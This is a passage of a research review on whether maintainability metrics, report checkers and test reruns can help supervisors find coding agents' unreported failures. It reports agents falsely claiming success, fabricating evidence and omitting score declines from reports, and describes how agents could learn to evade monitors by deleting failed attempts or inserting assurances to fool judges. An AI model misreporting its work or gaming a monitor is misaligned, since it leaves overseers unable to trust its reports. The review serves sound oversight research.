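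*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares agents' claims with final outcomes. The larger of its two datasets contains 1,730 failed customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or processing a return. Agents wrongly announced success in 45% of the airline failures and 48% of the retail failures, but in only 3% of the telecom failures. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the result independently, which may have kept agents from announcing success too early. However, telecom was the only domain with this check, and it differed from the others in other ways too.

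The other dataset, AppWorld, is closer to coding. Agents operate simulated apps for shopping, music and payments by calling their programming interfaces, and finish by recording "success" or "fail" in a database. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs in which they could record either. The agents were old models such as GPT-4o, so the exact rate means little today.

In the AppWorld runs, the best predictors of a false "success" were long series of calls that read data and changed nothing. Repeated attempts to make the same change, such as placing an order two or three times, were more typical of runs in which the agent recorded "fail". If coding agents behave the same way, leftover code from abandoned attempts would be more common when an agent honestly reports failure than when it falsely reports success, so it would be a misleading sign of unreported failure.

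### Unnoticed, omitted and disclosed failures

The studies count different things, but most of their cases fit one of the three kinds of failure in the date-parser table: those the agent didn't notice, those it noticed but left out of its report, and those it disclosed.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on failures that agents did not notice. Human annotators, working from drafts by a language model, labelled 1,184 failed runs by agents using 2025 models on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In about 28% of the failed runs, no visible error signal appeared. In the others, the signal often came late. The median decisive mistake came at step 7, and the median first sign of trouble came around step 16.

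In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing repository. Its command to enter the repository's folder failed without an error message, and it built the whole site in the wrong place. The problem surfaced at step 23, when GPT-5 tried to save its work to the repository. If the task had ended a step earlier, nothing in the output would have contradicted a report of success.

Agents often carry on despite error signals. They responded to an error signal in only 37% of failed runs before the point after which the run never recovered, compared with 92% of successful runs. On staged work in the FeatureArc benchmark, agents almost never noticed a mistake they had made in an earlier stage.

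Failures that an agent noticed but did not report are harder to count. Zhao and colleagues found that agents fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, claiming a result and backing it with false evidence. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after the point of no recovery. This timing suggests that fabrication usually follows a failure rather than causing it, but does not show that the agent had recognised the failure.

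*AgentSWE* contains a clearer case. While improving an office assistant, DeepSeek-V4-Flash noted after one round that four tasks had got worse, including one that fell from 97 points to 0. The version from that round was delivered, and the agent's final report left out all four declines. The report also described two tasks as stuck at zero in every round, although the agent had recorded scores of 36 and 22 for one of them.

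Even here, the false report does not prove that the agent meant to deceive. Its earlier notes may no longer have been in its input, as can happen when Codex shortens a long history. In OverclaimBench, the tool calls prove that an agent skipped a file, but the agent may never have compared the files it opened with the list it was given. Smyth and colleagues deliberately defined overclaiming so that it requires no judgement about intent. They suspect that training has rewarded reports that look complete, but they did not test this. OpenAI had begun rewarding models for admitting that a task was impossible before it released the GPT-5.6 models, which still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their unfinished reviews.

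Agents disclose a large minority of their failures. They admitted the gap in 19.6% of the unfinished reviews in OverclaimBench and acknowledged the failure in 44% of the customer-service failures that Advani examined. Code debt adds little when the agent has already disclosed the failure. It could help most with failures that the agent noticed but left out of its report, since the agent may have tried to repair them. The size of this group is also the least certain.

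### Checking reports against the trajectory

A more direct way to find false reports is to compare each claim with the trajectory. Yang and colleagues built a tool for this called FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra. It splits a report into checkable claims, searches the earlier records for evidence on each one, and returns a judgement with the relevant excerpts. It also has instructions based on the researchers' categories of error. The baseline used the same model and records, but its only instruction was to find unfaithful claims.

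The researchers tested both on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Method | Precision | Recall | False claims missed, of 484 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 90.9% | 87.0% | 63 | 42 |
| Baseline | 78.8% | 59.7% | 195 | 78 |

Precision is the share of flagged claims that were unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the method flagged. In one report, an agent described a list as having "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught the difference, but the baseline did not. FaithDetector can be too strict. It rejected a claim that an installation command had created a file. The command normally creates that file, but the agent hadn't checked for it afterwards.

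These results may somewhat overstate the detector's accuracy. The researchers left out claims they could not settle, which are probably the hardest, and they acknowledge that their labels may share errors with the detector. All the sessions came from public repositories, so the detector's accuracy on private company code is unknown.

Advani got much worse results from AI judges. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, read customer-service trajectories and judged whether the agent had completed the task. Advani scored the judges by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and no judge exceeded 0.65 under any prompt, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of success.

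A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. When it flagged the most suspicious tenth of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. But it had partly learned the vocabulary of each business, and its score fell to 0.67 when it was moved between airline and retail tasks. Rewriting honest reports of failure in a confident style also changed its classification in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases.

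Two differences probably explain most of the gap between the studies. FaithDetector uses a much newer model, and it checks one claim at a time, whereas Advani's judges gave a verdict on a whole run. FaithDetector's question is also easier, because it has to decide only whether the records support a claim, while Advani's judges had to work out whether the task had succeeded.

For the same reason, FaithDetector can't find a failure that left no sign in the trajectory. To find one, a supervisor needs new tests, or at least the original requirements. Zhao and colleagues had a separate model monitor unfinished runs. It identified 18% of the runs that were already beyond recovery when given only the task's name, and 29% when also given the core requirements.

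### Whether false reports go with code debt

None of the studies of agents' reports measured duplication, dead code or churn in the same runs, and none of the studies of code debt checked whether the agents' reports were true. These studies therefore provide no estimate of how much more often code debt accompanies a false report than a true one. The hypothesis depends on that link, and a supervisor would need the ratio to use code debt as evidence of unreported failure.

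*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), a typical study of agents' code, follows agents through a series of tasks in one repository and measures what they read, reuse and write anew. On average, agents read 83.6% of the relevant existing code in the first task but only 35.4% in the fifth, though they kept solving tasks correctly. This drop in reading is a good explanation for duplication in successful work. The study does not measure what the agents told their users.

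The closest evidence of a link comes from Tang and colleagues, who found a weak association between faulty code and inaccurate self-reporting. The two occurred in the same session 1.2 times as often as they would if they were unrelated. For example, if 20% of sessions contained faulty code and 25% contained a false report, both would appear in 6% of sessions instead of the 5% expected by chance. However, "faulty" here means that the code did not work, not that it was repetitive or cluttered. Developers who find a bug are also more likely to notice that the agent had called the work finished, which could inflate the association.

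*AgentSWE* used an AI judge to grade the source code of all 50 newly created agents without running it, and researchers also checked the final reports from 42 of those runs. The paper compared the code grades with performance, but not with the accuracy of the reports. Excluding the weakest model, agents that scored zero on hidden cases had an average code grade of 44.2, compared with 45.8 for the rest. The grade covered many things besides maintainability, but it barely differed between agents that worked and those that didn't.

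Zhao and colleagues describe runs that fit the hypothesis more closely. In 41% of the runs with fabricated success, or about 11% of all failed runs, the agent also spent time on work that could not help, such as fixing the wrong problem or repeating a failed strategy. Some of these runs probably included work that was later discarded or replaced, but the annotators did not record whether any of it remained in the final files.

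Researchers could test the link with existing data. Baumann and colleagues traced the origin and fate of each line of agent-written code in SWE-chat, and Yang and colleagues labelled 435 reports from the same collection. Combining the two datasets would show whether agents had overwritten more of their own code before false reports than before other reports. Researchers could also run a standard search for clones and unused functions in the final patches. If residue appeared in 30% of the sessions with no false claim, the sample would probably be large enough to detect a rate of about 44% in the sessions with one, but not a difference of a few points.

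## Whether maintainability metrics could help to oversee agents

Until researchers measure the link between code debt and false reports, nobody can know how well a maintainability metric would detect unreported failures. The metric would be useful if it helped a supervisor find more failures than random checks would, with less effort than other methods, even if it were wrong most of the time.

### A metric as a diagnostic test

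To act on a metric, a supervisor picks a threshold and flags every run above it. The flag then works like a medical test, and three numbers describe it:

- Sensitivity is the share of runs with an unreported failure that get a flag.
- The false-positive rate is the share of all other runs that get a flag.
- Precision is the share of flagged runs that really hide a failure.

Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000 runs, and 100 of them contain an unreported failure. A flag for duplicated and unused code marks 60 of those 100 runs and 180 of the other 900. Its sensitivity is 60%, its false-positive rate is 20%, and its precision is 60/240, or 25%. A supervisor who inspects all 240 flagged runs will find 60 failures, compared with about 24 in 240 runs chosen at random. The other 40 failures are in the 760 runs without a flag.

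Precision also depends on how common hidden failures are. If r is the share of runs that hide one,

precision = (sensitivity × r) / (sensitivity × r + false-positive rate × (1 − r)).

The table applies the same flag to 1,000 runs with different failure rates.

| Runs that hide a failure | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 198 | 3% |
| 50 | 30 | 190 | 14% |
| 100 | 60 | 180 | 25% |
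| 300 | 180 | 140 | 56% |

If agents improve and hidden failures become rarer, a larger share of flags will be false alarms, even though the metric works as well as before.

The closest measured signal is weaker than this hypothetical one. Shu and colleagues counted cycles of failed or overwritten edits, which appeared in 8.8% of failed runs and 5.0% of successful ones. Among the 1,000 runs, a flag with those rates would catch about 9 of the 100 failures and wrongly flag 45 of the 900 successes.

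A metric can also miss faults that barely change the structure of the code. For example, *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026), another account of the CodeThread experiment, describes agents that return `None` by default where the human version raises an error.

### The record in human software

A program can compute maintainability metrics for every patch with little computing power and without a human reader or another language model. It needs only the code, so it works even when the agent's reasoning is unavailable. Confident closing messages from the agent, which influenced Advani's AI judges, can't affect the result.

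Metrics also have a long record in software written by people. Nagappan and Ball studied the changes between Windows Server 2003 and its first service pack. The system had almost 45 million lines of code in 2,465 binaries, the compiled files that make up the product. They tried to predict each binary's defect density, which is its number of defects per thousand lines. Absolute measures, such as the number of changed lines, explained only about 5% of the variation between binaries. Eight relative measures together explained 81%. Four of them were:

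- added and changed lines / total lines
- deleted lines / total lines
- changed files / all files
- number of changes / changed files

Nagappan and Ball checked the predictions by fitting a model to 1,645 of the binaries and applying it to the other 820. The rank correlation between predicted and actual defect density was 0.93. A related model classified binaries as fault-prone or not with about 89% accuracy.

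Part of this fit may arise because defect density and two of the eight measures are all divided by the number of lines, which can make them rise and fall together even if changes and defects are unrelated. The data also come from a single product.

The time scale is a larger problem for supervising agents. Nagappan and Ball measured churn between two releases using a version control system, which recorded a file only when a developer checked it out or in. They note that such data miss repeated edits between check-out and check-in, which is when an agent's failed attempts mostly happen. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, notes that agents delete a lot of code and that researchers have traditionally associated churn with defects, but adds that high churn may not always be a problem in agents' work.

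### Size as a confounder

Longer code usually contains more defects, so a metric that rises with size can appear to predict defects even if it adds no information beyond a line count. El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel tested this in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics* (1999; journal version 2001), using a large telecommunications framework written in C++. They studied metrics for classes, the units that group data with the functions that use it. The metrics they expected to matter were associated with faults that had caused failures in use when each was tested alone, but none was after they controlled for class size.

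Patch size could mislead a supervisor who uses a maintainability flag to look for hidden failures. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 agent patches, half are large, and these contain hidden failures four times as often as the small ones because they come from harder tasks. The flag marks half of the large patches and a tenth of the small ones, whether or not they work. Flagged patches would therefore contain hidden failures more often than unflagged ones, even though the flag can't distinguish working patches from failing ones of the same size.

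| Patches | Failures | Failures with a flag | Sound patches | Sound patches with a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 large | 80 | 40 (50%) | 420 | 210 (50%) |
| 500 small | 20 | 2 (10%) | 480 | 48 (10%) |
| All 1,000 | 100 | 42 (42%) | 900 | 258 (29%) |

The flag does not help to identify failures among patches of the same size, although across all patches it marks 42% of the failures and only 29% of the rest. A supervisor who inspected the flagged patches would find failures in 14% of them, while one who ignored the flag and inspected large patches would find failures in 16%.

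Kraishan, who compared five agents, warns that the size of pull requests can distort comparisons. He searched the added code for patterns linked to security weaknesses, such as passwords written directly into a program. At least one such pattern appeared in 9.5% of Claude Code's pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. But Claude Code's pull requests were much larger, and the difference per line of code was negligible.

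Researchers have disputed whether to control for size at all. Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, argues that size is not a confounder, because a confounder must causally precede the variable it distorts, and nobody can measure a class's size before many of the other metrics. If poor design makes code longer and the extra length leads to defects, controlling for size removes part of the effect the metric is meant to detect.

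In *Does class size matter?*, Tahir, Bennin and colleagues (2021) tested whether seven code metrics are related to defects indirectly, through class size, in 23 software systems. Size consistently accounted for part of the relationship for only one metric, which counts the connections between a class and other classes. Results for most of the others varied from system to system, so Tahir and colleagues recommend that teams check the effect of size in their own data.

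A supervisor can use a maintainability metric without settling the causal dispute, as long as the metric still separates failures from successes among patches of similar size. If it doesn't, a line count would be just as useful.

### Differences between agents and projects

A metric threshold that works in one project may fail in another. *Mining Metrics to Predict Component Failures* (Nagappan, Ball and Zeller, 2006) examined five Microsoft systems and found that complexity correlated with failures after release, but that no single set of complexity metrics was the best predictor for all five.

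Coding style also differs between agents. In Kraishan's data, the median Claude Code pull request had code nested four levels deep, compared with three for the other agents and for people. A fixed limit on nesting would flag Claude Code more often, even though its changes were not reverted measurably more often than human ones.

Because agents differ in how much code they normally duplicate, it is best to compare each agent with its own past work. For example, duplicated lines might make up 10% of one agent's average patch, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and 24% of another's, with a standard deviation of 6. A new patch with 22% duplicated lines would then be three standard deviations above the first agent's average but slightly below the second's.

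Overseeing agents with maintainability metrics requires the agents to behave consistently, and there is some evidence that they do. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) covers 143,209 trajectories and found that agents with nearly the same success rate worked in reproducibly different ways. The agents could still be told apart by their behaviour in other repositories and programming languages. But their behaviour also changed with the model, harness and reasoning effort, so a supervisor would need a new baseline after each major update.

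A baseline can also hide a constant fault. If an agent adds an error-suppressing handler to every patch, no single patch will look unusual.

### Metrics that agents learn to lower

Agents can improve a metric without failing less often, as they did under SlopCodeBench's anti-slop prompt and in the experiment by Chapados and colleagues.

Training could do more damage than a prompt. If a developer rewards a model for leaving little duplicated code, the model may learn to delete failed attempts before it finishes, or to reword a copied block until the clone detector no longer detects it. Its failures would be as common as before but harder to find.

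Yang and colleagues warn of a similar risk with tools that detect false reports, because a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model that had to predict the output of software tools learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions. This raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate.

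Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the monitor's metrics out of training and hiding the scores from the agent. They could still train for tidy code using other metrics, but many measures of code debt overlap, so training on one will probably change the others. Choosing between models by their flag rates also favours models that avoid flags, even if nobody trained them to. Teams also have good reasons to ask for clean code, so a supervisor should compare only runs that had similar instructions.

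### Rerunning earlier tests

A test of earlier work is harder to pass without working code, especially if the supervisor runs a copy that the agent can't edit. In SWE-Maintain, such tests also predicted later trouble, while measures of the code's structure did not.

Pan and colleagues therefore advise teams to rerun the tests of earlier tasks after every agent change, and consider this more important for later maintenance than reviewing the code's style or structure. Rerunning the tests becomes more important over a sequence of tasks. Agents that started from their own code had a success rate 4.0 percentage points lower on the second task, and 7.2 points lower on the third, than agents that started from the developers' code. No combination of agent and model passed all the tests through all three tasks in more than 24% of the sequences.

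Often, however, there is no suitable test to rerun. For 108 of the 300 changes that Pan and colleagues took from real projects, the developers had changed no tests, or their tests couldn't distinguish a correct version from the code before the change. The researchers wrote new tests for these, but an ordinary supervisor wouldn't have them.

Earlier tests also can't check a new feature, so they would miss the swapped days and months in the date-parser example. They occasionally raise a false alarm because a later request deliberately changed the old behaviour.

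### Churn and other signals within a run

Churn within a run fills the gap in Nagappan and Ball's data and is more direct evidence of failed attempts than anything in the final patch. But hard tasks probably lead to both more rework and more failures, so high churn may only indicate that a task was hard.

Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Continue or Restart?* how misleading this can be. They analysed 147,002 runs, many of them repeated attempts at the same task. One of their models predicted success from the task description and the agent's early behaviour, including edits, errors, repeated commands and tests. They scored it by AUC, the ranking measure Advani used for AI judges, on which guessing scores 0.5.

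In the main dataset, after 20,000 tokens, the model's AUC was 0.61 across all runs but about 0.50, or chance, for attempts at the same task. Its predictions partly reflected how hard each task was, but they didn't help identify which attempts would fail. A small language model trained to compare attempts did no better. A predictor based only on how often agents solved each task reached an AUC of 0.97 across all runs, even though it gave every attempt at a task the same score.

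The signal improved slightly as runs went on. Within a task, the AUC was 0.54 after 40,000 tokens and 0.56 after 60,000, when only 23% of the runs were still active. A supervisor who waits for the finished run has more evidence than this early monitor had, but the result is still a good reason to distrust any churn metric tested only across different tasks.

Using weak signals to stop runs can reduce the number of tasks solved. Srinivasan and colleagues simulated stopping the lower-scoring half of active runs after 20,000 tokens and starting again, with a total limit of 75,000 tokens. In the main dataset, this solved 41.5% of tasks, compared with 46.2% when every run continued. Letting every run continue was also better in the other three settings.

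*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) is more optimistic about behavioural signals. The relationship between run length and success reversed depending on whether the analysis controlled for the agent or for task difficulty, so length alone is a poor warning sign. Success was more consistently associated with agents that read the relevant code before editing and tested thoroughly. The paper suggests watching the first ten steps for premature edits. But these habits were stable within each agent, so they may be more useful for choosing an agent than for finding its failed runs.

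### Checking reports against the record

Report detectors test the agent's claims directly. FaithDetector flagged 87% of unfaithful claims and about 2% of faithful ones, which is far better than the invented code metric. Even so, the reports in the test contained almost six claims on average, so if the errors were independent, about one in eight fully accurate reports would be falsely flagged at least once.

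The method needs the trajectory and a capable model to read it, so it takes more resources than counting clones. Yang and colleagues recommend running such checks routinely but concentrating them on claims that people rely on when deciding what to merge or deploy. In one of their cases, the agent's comparison of two directories was still usable despite a miscount. In another, the agent said a new fix was already in a pull request that had actually merged an hour earlier without it.

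Yang and colleagues also want reports to state what the agent checked, under which conditions, and what it left unchecked, which would make later checks easier. They suggest comparing accurate reports with overcautious ones as well as overstated ones, because rewarding only the absence of false claims could teach agents to leave out useful information.

### METR's study of patches that pass their tests

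Human reviewers can reject work for reasons that neither a test nor an agent's report covers. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how often they do so. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. Most of the patches had passed the hidden tests of SWE-bench Verified. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

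The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that these projects had already merged, and accepted only about 68% of them. METR used that rate as its baseline, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when judged by the automatic tests. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for inconsistent decisions.

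Maintainers gave one of three main reasons for a rejection:

- The patch didn't fix the issue or contained bugs.
- The patch broke other code.
- The code was of poor quality, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards.

The first two are failures that the benchmark's tests missed. The third is closer to code debt and doesn't show whether the agent's report was true. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude Opus 4's patches passed review barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of its unsuccessful patches had only quality problems rather than test failures. GPT-5's code quality was considerably worse than that of the Claude models.

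METR removed leftover debugging files before the review, because nobody had told the agents to delete them. This was fair to the agents, but it removed some evidence that might have helped maintainers spot a failure.

Unlike in normal review, maintainers also couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, and the agents couldn't revise their work after feedback. All five models are more than a year old. Review itself is noisy too, since maintainers in the human baseline rejected almost a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted. Human review can find problems that the cheaper methods miss, but a rejection doesn't prove that the patch failed.

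### The "agentic entropy" proposal

*Beyond the 'Diff'* proposes to supervise the agent's process as well as its patch. Its term "agentic entropy" means the gradual drift of a program away from its intended design as agents make changes that work locally. The proposed system has three parts:

1. People write the program's design rules in a form that software can read.
2. A monitor records the agent's tool calls and stated plans, and a "deviation detector" compares them with the rules.
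3. A graph links the agent's reasoning to its actions, so that a reviewer can see where it departed from the design.

In the paper's product-catalogue example, the detector would flag the agent's plan to query the database directly, before the agent committed the change. The system would also estimate how well reviewers can still reconstruct what the agent did, to warn when they no longer understand the work they approve.

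The paper does not test the system, and its example does not show that the detector needs the agent's reasoning. An ordinary static check that forbids database queries outside the module would find the same fault from the patch alone. The reasoning would be more useful when the agent makes a bad decision that no rule anticipated, but the detector would then have no rule to compare it with. The swapped dates in the date-parser example also break no design rule. The proposal therefore seems better suited to protecting a program's structure than to finding unreported failures.

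Luo and colleagues come closest to testing supervision that looks beyond the patch. In their most successful method, an AI reviewer reads the trajectory and lists questions before it inspects the code. Each question is linked to a piece of evidence, a place in the code and a possible counterexample. They separately analysed 51 review comments that explained why a solution had failed its hidden tests. Reviewers with only the patch and the repository found 22.9% of these problems on average, while those that used the list of questions found 40.4%.

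One case shows how a failed attempt can lead to a remaining fault. An agent was adding settings to FastAPI, a library for building web services, and a test failed because the wrong setting took priority. The agent repaired the code, and all 11 of its tests passed. The reviewer's list included the earlier failure and the question of whether the repair also worked when one group of web addresses was nested inside another. It didn't, because the code treated an unspecified setting as switched off.

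Some of the improvement may come simply from seeing the user's request, which is part of the trajectory. Reviewers who had only the patch and the repository received no description of the task, and knowing what the user wanted would help anyone find a missing requirement. To measure what the rest of the trajectory adds, researchers would have to give the request to both groups.

### How a monitor could choose work to inspect

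Given the weaknesses of code metrics, a monitor should use them to rank work for inspection and leave the verdict to stronger checks. It could work as follows:

1. Save the patch and the trajectory before any cleanup agent changes the code.
2. Rerun the earlier tests from a protected copy, and send every unexplained failure to a person.
3. Measure duplication, unused code, complexity and within-run churn, and compare the results with the same agent's earlier patches of similar size in the same project.
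4. Rank the runs, giving extra weight to work where a mistake would be costly.
5. Inspect the highest-ranked runs and a random sample of the rest, by checking the report against the trajectory and writing new tests for the original request.
6. Keep the scores out of the agent's prompts and training data.

The ranking could also use the history of the changed files. *Will It Survive?* found that a file's size and recent history predicted later modification better than the content of the agent's code, and recommends basing merge-time warnings on that history. The paper predicted changes of any kind, though, so the usefulness of file history for finding failures is untested.

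With the random sample in step 5, a supervisor would find somewhat fewer failures. Suppose the supervisor has time to inspect 100 of the 1,000 runs in the first example. Inspecting 80 flagged runs and 20 unflagged ones would reveal about 21 failures, compared with 25 if all 100 were flagged and 10 if all 100 were chosen at random. But without the unflagged runs, the supervisor could not estimate how many failures the flag misses, or detect whether agents had learned to avoid it.

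### What a validation study would have to measure

A validation study would begin with complete runs, including the failed and discarded ones that repository studies miss. For each run, researchers would record the metrics, whether the work met the user's request, and whether the final report disclosed any failure. Hidden tests could show whether the work met the request in many cases, but METR's results show that people should also review some of the patches that pass. Those reviewers shouldn't see the metrics. They will still see the code, so they need to judge its correctness separately from its tidiness.

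The most useful comparison is among runs in which the agent claims success, because Advani's results suggest that traces of repeated attempts may be more typical of failures the agent admits than of failures it doesn't report.

Researchers should also compare attempts by the same agent at the same task, as Srinivasan and colleagues did. For a debt metric, the score would be

within-task AUC = (pairs in which the hidden failure has more debt + half of the tied pairs) / (all pairs of a hidden failure and a success on the same task).

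If an agent attempts a task seven times, with three hidden failures and four successes, pairing each failure with each success gives 12 pairs. If the failure has more debt in eight of them and there are no ties, the score is 8/12, or 0.67. Many tasks would contribute nothing, because repeated attempts usually end the same way. In Srinivasan and colleagues' main dataset, only 1,737 of 6,306 tasks had both a success and a failure among the runs still active after 20,000 tokens.

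A metric that scored 0.5 on this test might still help by identifying hard tasks. To find out, researchers would rank the runs using patch size, file history and the results of earlier tests. They would then rank the runs again with the code metrics added, and count how many more hidden failures a supervisor would find in the same number of inspections.

A study of such a flag would need a large sample. In the first invented example, the flag was three times as common in runs with hidden failures as in the others. With 1,000 independent runs, the 95% interval for that ratio would be about 2.4 to 3.7. A weaker flag that marked 30% of hidden failures and 20% of other runs would have a ratio of 1.5, with an interval of about 1.1 to 2.1. Repeated attempts at one task are not independent, so a real study would need more runs to reach the same precision.

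Researchers should fix their thresholds and definitions before they see the results. Goel and colleagues' main conclusion, for example, depended on whether they counted test files. Researchers should then test the thresholds on projects and model versions they did not use to set them.

Finally, the study should repeat the test with agents instructed to write clean code. If the metric flags these agents less often but their hidden failures are just as common, it has lost sensitivity. A company whose agents already have such instructions would need to know this before relying on the metric.
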